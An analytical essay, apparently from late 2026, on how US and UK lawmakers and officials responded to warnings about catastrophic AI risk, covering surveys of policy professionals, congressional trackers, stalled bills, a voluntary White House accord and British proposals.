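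Coxon said that leaving was his own decision. He told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it, though he acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to spread it. On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether he had worked with any third parties, and Coxon answered, "Not at all." Two weeks later the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm had been working with him. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* says the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and a 9 September email in which the firm tried to book an interview for him. The firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

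If the report is accurate, the answer to Baier was misleading, but the narrower statement to the Post could still be true. Coxon did plan at least some of the publicity, since he had talked to the Wall Street Journal in advance. But people who quit a job to warn the public usually want to be heard, and hiring help to get on television would not make the warning false. Obsolete counters that no artificial campaign could produce over 100 million views in a day. That is plausible given the scale, though a network of advocates may still have given the posts their initial reach.

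Coordination matters more for how lawmakers should count opinions. Ten people who share friends, funders and a reading list provide less evidence than ten who reached the same conclusion separately. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) accepts that Coxon's fears are heartfelt, but says that before Coxon joined either company, he belonged to a movement that feared AI. If so, his inside experience did not convert him, and it adds less to the case than it seemed to.

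The suspicion that Anthropic benefits is harder to support. Strict rules can protect a large company from smaller rivals, but Coxon accused Anthropic itself of irresponsibility, and Sanders's proposed ban would end its most ambitious work. Opponents of regulation were also organised. Obsolete describes a group linked to an AI industry political fund, whose marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 a video to warn about Chinese AI.

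Trump rejected the warnings, arguing that the United States must stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) quotes his September speech: "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser." This argument concerns the danger of slowing down and doesn't address how likely AI is to escape control. Winning the race would not protect the United States if an uncontrollable system would be as dangerous to its makers as to everyone else. Trump's argument is stronger against a purely national pause, which China might not join. Sanders's bill is meant to address this by making an international ban American policy, but it cannot make China agree.

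### What officials think

Politicians' public statements may not reflect their beliefs, since a senator can sound alarmed because voters are alarmed. An anonymous survey would avoid part of this problem. The research firm Povaddo (2026) surveyed 301 people who work on public policy, including lawmakers, their staff, advocates and analysts. In the United States, 41% of respondents called AI an existential threat to humanity, compared with 29% in Europe.

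Povaddo collected these figures between 6 and 18 January and published them on 1 May, so they show that many policy professionals were worried six months before the break-in, but not how anyone reacted to it. The firm surveyed 151 people in the United States and 150 in the European Union, all from its own panel. Even with random samples of that size, the margin of error on the 12-point gap would have been about 11 points. Povaddo didn't say in its announcement how many respondents were elected, and the phrase "existential threat" doesn't specify a probability or a date.

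Other researchers have classified members of Congress by what they say. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), a tracker published on 19 November, gives 42 senators and 120 House members of the incoming Congress an A or a B for taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. An earlier tracker, from January, found only about 20 members who took artificial general intelligence seriously, and found no substantial statements about AI from 151 members.

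The growth from 20 to 162 almost certainly overstates the change. The two trackers differed in their questions, the members they covered and the scales they used. AI models did most of the rating in both. Amram had Claude grade everyone, then checked the grades of nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members. A model that searches for statements will also find more of them after a month in which people were talking a lot about AI. In the January tracker, most of the members most worried about a threat to humanity were Democrats, but this worry otherwise had little connection to ideology.

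A journalist at NOTUS, a Washington news site, sorted 256 members by their general attitude to AI and found a much clearer division between the parties. Nearly 70% of Republicans were mostly positive and nearly 60% of Democrats were mostly critical, while fewer than 15% of each party held the opposite view. The article seems to date from June 2026, before the break-in. It also covers AI as a whole, including data centres and state laws, so a member could count as positive and still fear that AI will cause human extinction.

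The author calls the method "inherently subjective". She emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their label, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed", many after anxious messages from their staff. If she had ignored the complaints, nearly 70% of Democrats would have counted as critical. The complaints suggest that in early summer many Democrats did not want voters or donors to see them as opponents of AI.

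*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, the second taken after the release of ChatGPT. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance and misinformation but also to benefit innovation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Democrats supported regulation more consistently, but by 2023 a majority of Republicans supported it too. That change may have come from ChatGPT's release or from the wide news coverage that came with it. These officials don't write national law, and both surveys are old by the standards of AI.

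### Whether politicians judge risks better than citizens

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues, 2018) compared how serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and ordinary citizens responded to decision problems. The politicians were no better at avoiding common decision errors, and on some problems they did worse. They were more inclined to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent, and more inclined to choose an option when the researchers presented it as existing policy. Their willingness to take risks also depended strongly on whether the same outcomes were presented as gains or losses.

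If American politicians are similar, the wording of the AI debate could affect them as much as its content. Trump describes caution as losing to China and Sanders describes speed as driving towards a cliff, so each presents his opponent's policy as the loss. A preference for existing policy would also help explain why Congress has passed nothing despite being so alarmed.

The experiment used hypothetical problems that did not involve AI. In practice, legislators have staff, hearings and opponents that may correct an individual's errors, but they also have party leaders and donors who may add others. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that politicians' alarm or calm rests on better analysis than the public's.

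### What had legal force by December

The bipartisan effort in the Senate slowed within three weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators to introduce a bill as early as the following week. Five days later, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that they were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. By 29 September, it was unclear whether senators could introduce anything before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

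On the same day, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It goes further than California's SB 53 in calling for outside audits, but unlike that law it carries no fines, so a company that ignores it risks only its reputation and Trump's displeasure.

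| Measure | Main demand | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban, and a pause on advanced AI | In committee; Sanders plans to revive it in January |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, independent audits and emergency powers to stop a model | A Democratic co-author is rewriting it |
| Bipartisan Senate safety bill | Proof of reasonable steps to prevent harm | Talks stalled in September |
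| White House accord | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | Signed, but voluntary |
| Sobel's bill | Ban on superintelligence in Britain | Opposed by the government in September |
| "Manchester Compact" | International agreement on keeping humans in control | Proposed for a summit in November 2027 |

As of early December, none of these measures legally required companies to do anything. Amram counted 120 House members whose statements showed that they took catastrophic risk seriously, but the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November. This doesn't prove that the others were insincere, since some may have wanted a stricter bill or objected to its limits on state laws.

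The elections improved the prospects for a law, but one is still not likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If every member voted and all Democrats agreed, they would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Cruz told the Associated Press that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress. Two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group to write AI bills and advise on incidents. One of its leaders is Nathaniel Moran, the Republican who asked about red lines at the 2025 hearing where Krishnamoorthi played the *Matrix* clip.

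Some opponents of heavy regulation welcome the threat of a veto. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a president who could shut down AI models might use the power against companies he dislikes. It recommends a clear threshold for what counts as catastrophic and a hearing before a judge. The risk of such abuse is a serious objection to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, but a judge would have to rule very quickly if an AI system were already spreading between computers.

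Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December. He said he was no expert but listened to experts, and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He also said he would "be rather safe than sorry". That principle supports doing something, but Congress can't use it to choose between audits, a pause and a permanent ban, which have very different drawbacks. Sanders quoted only worried experts, so his listeners would not have learned that others put the chance near zero.

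The British government became more alarmed but did not adopt the ban. On 18 November, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that the Welsh MP would open the debate, which suggests that Sobel's bill had not been fully debated. On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was near a "tipping point" where AI could improve itself with little human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces a cabinet committee on AI and the plan for a Manchester Compact, which resembles the international half of the 70 lawmakers' request.

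Burnham had more recent reasons for concern than their letter. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reported that his government was treating a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions as AI-enabled, though investigators had not established who was responsible. Burnham also said that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Yet the AI Security Institute, which advises him, said it was "highly uncertain" how fast AI would advance.

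The Senate did move forward on a more familiar problem on 9 November, when it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal building permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring thought Congress might also restrict exports of AI chips to China before the end of the year. Senators of both parties could support these measures without agreeing on whether AI might escape human control.
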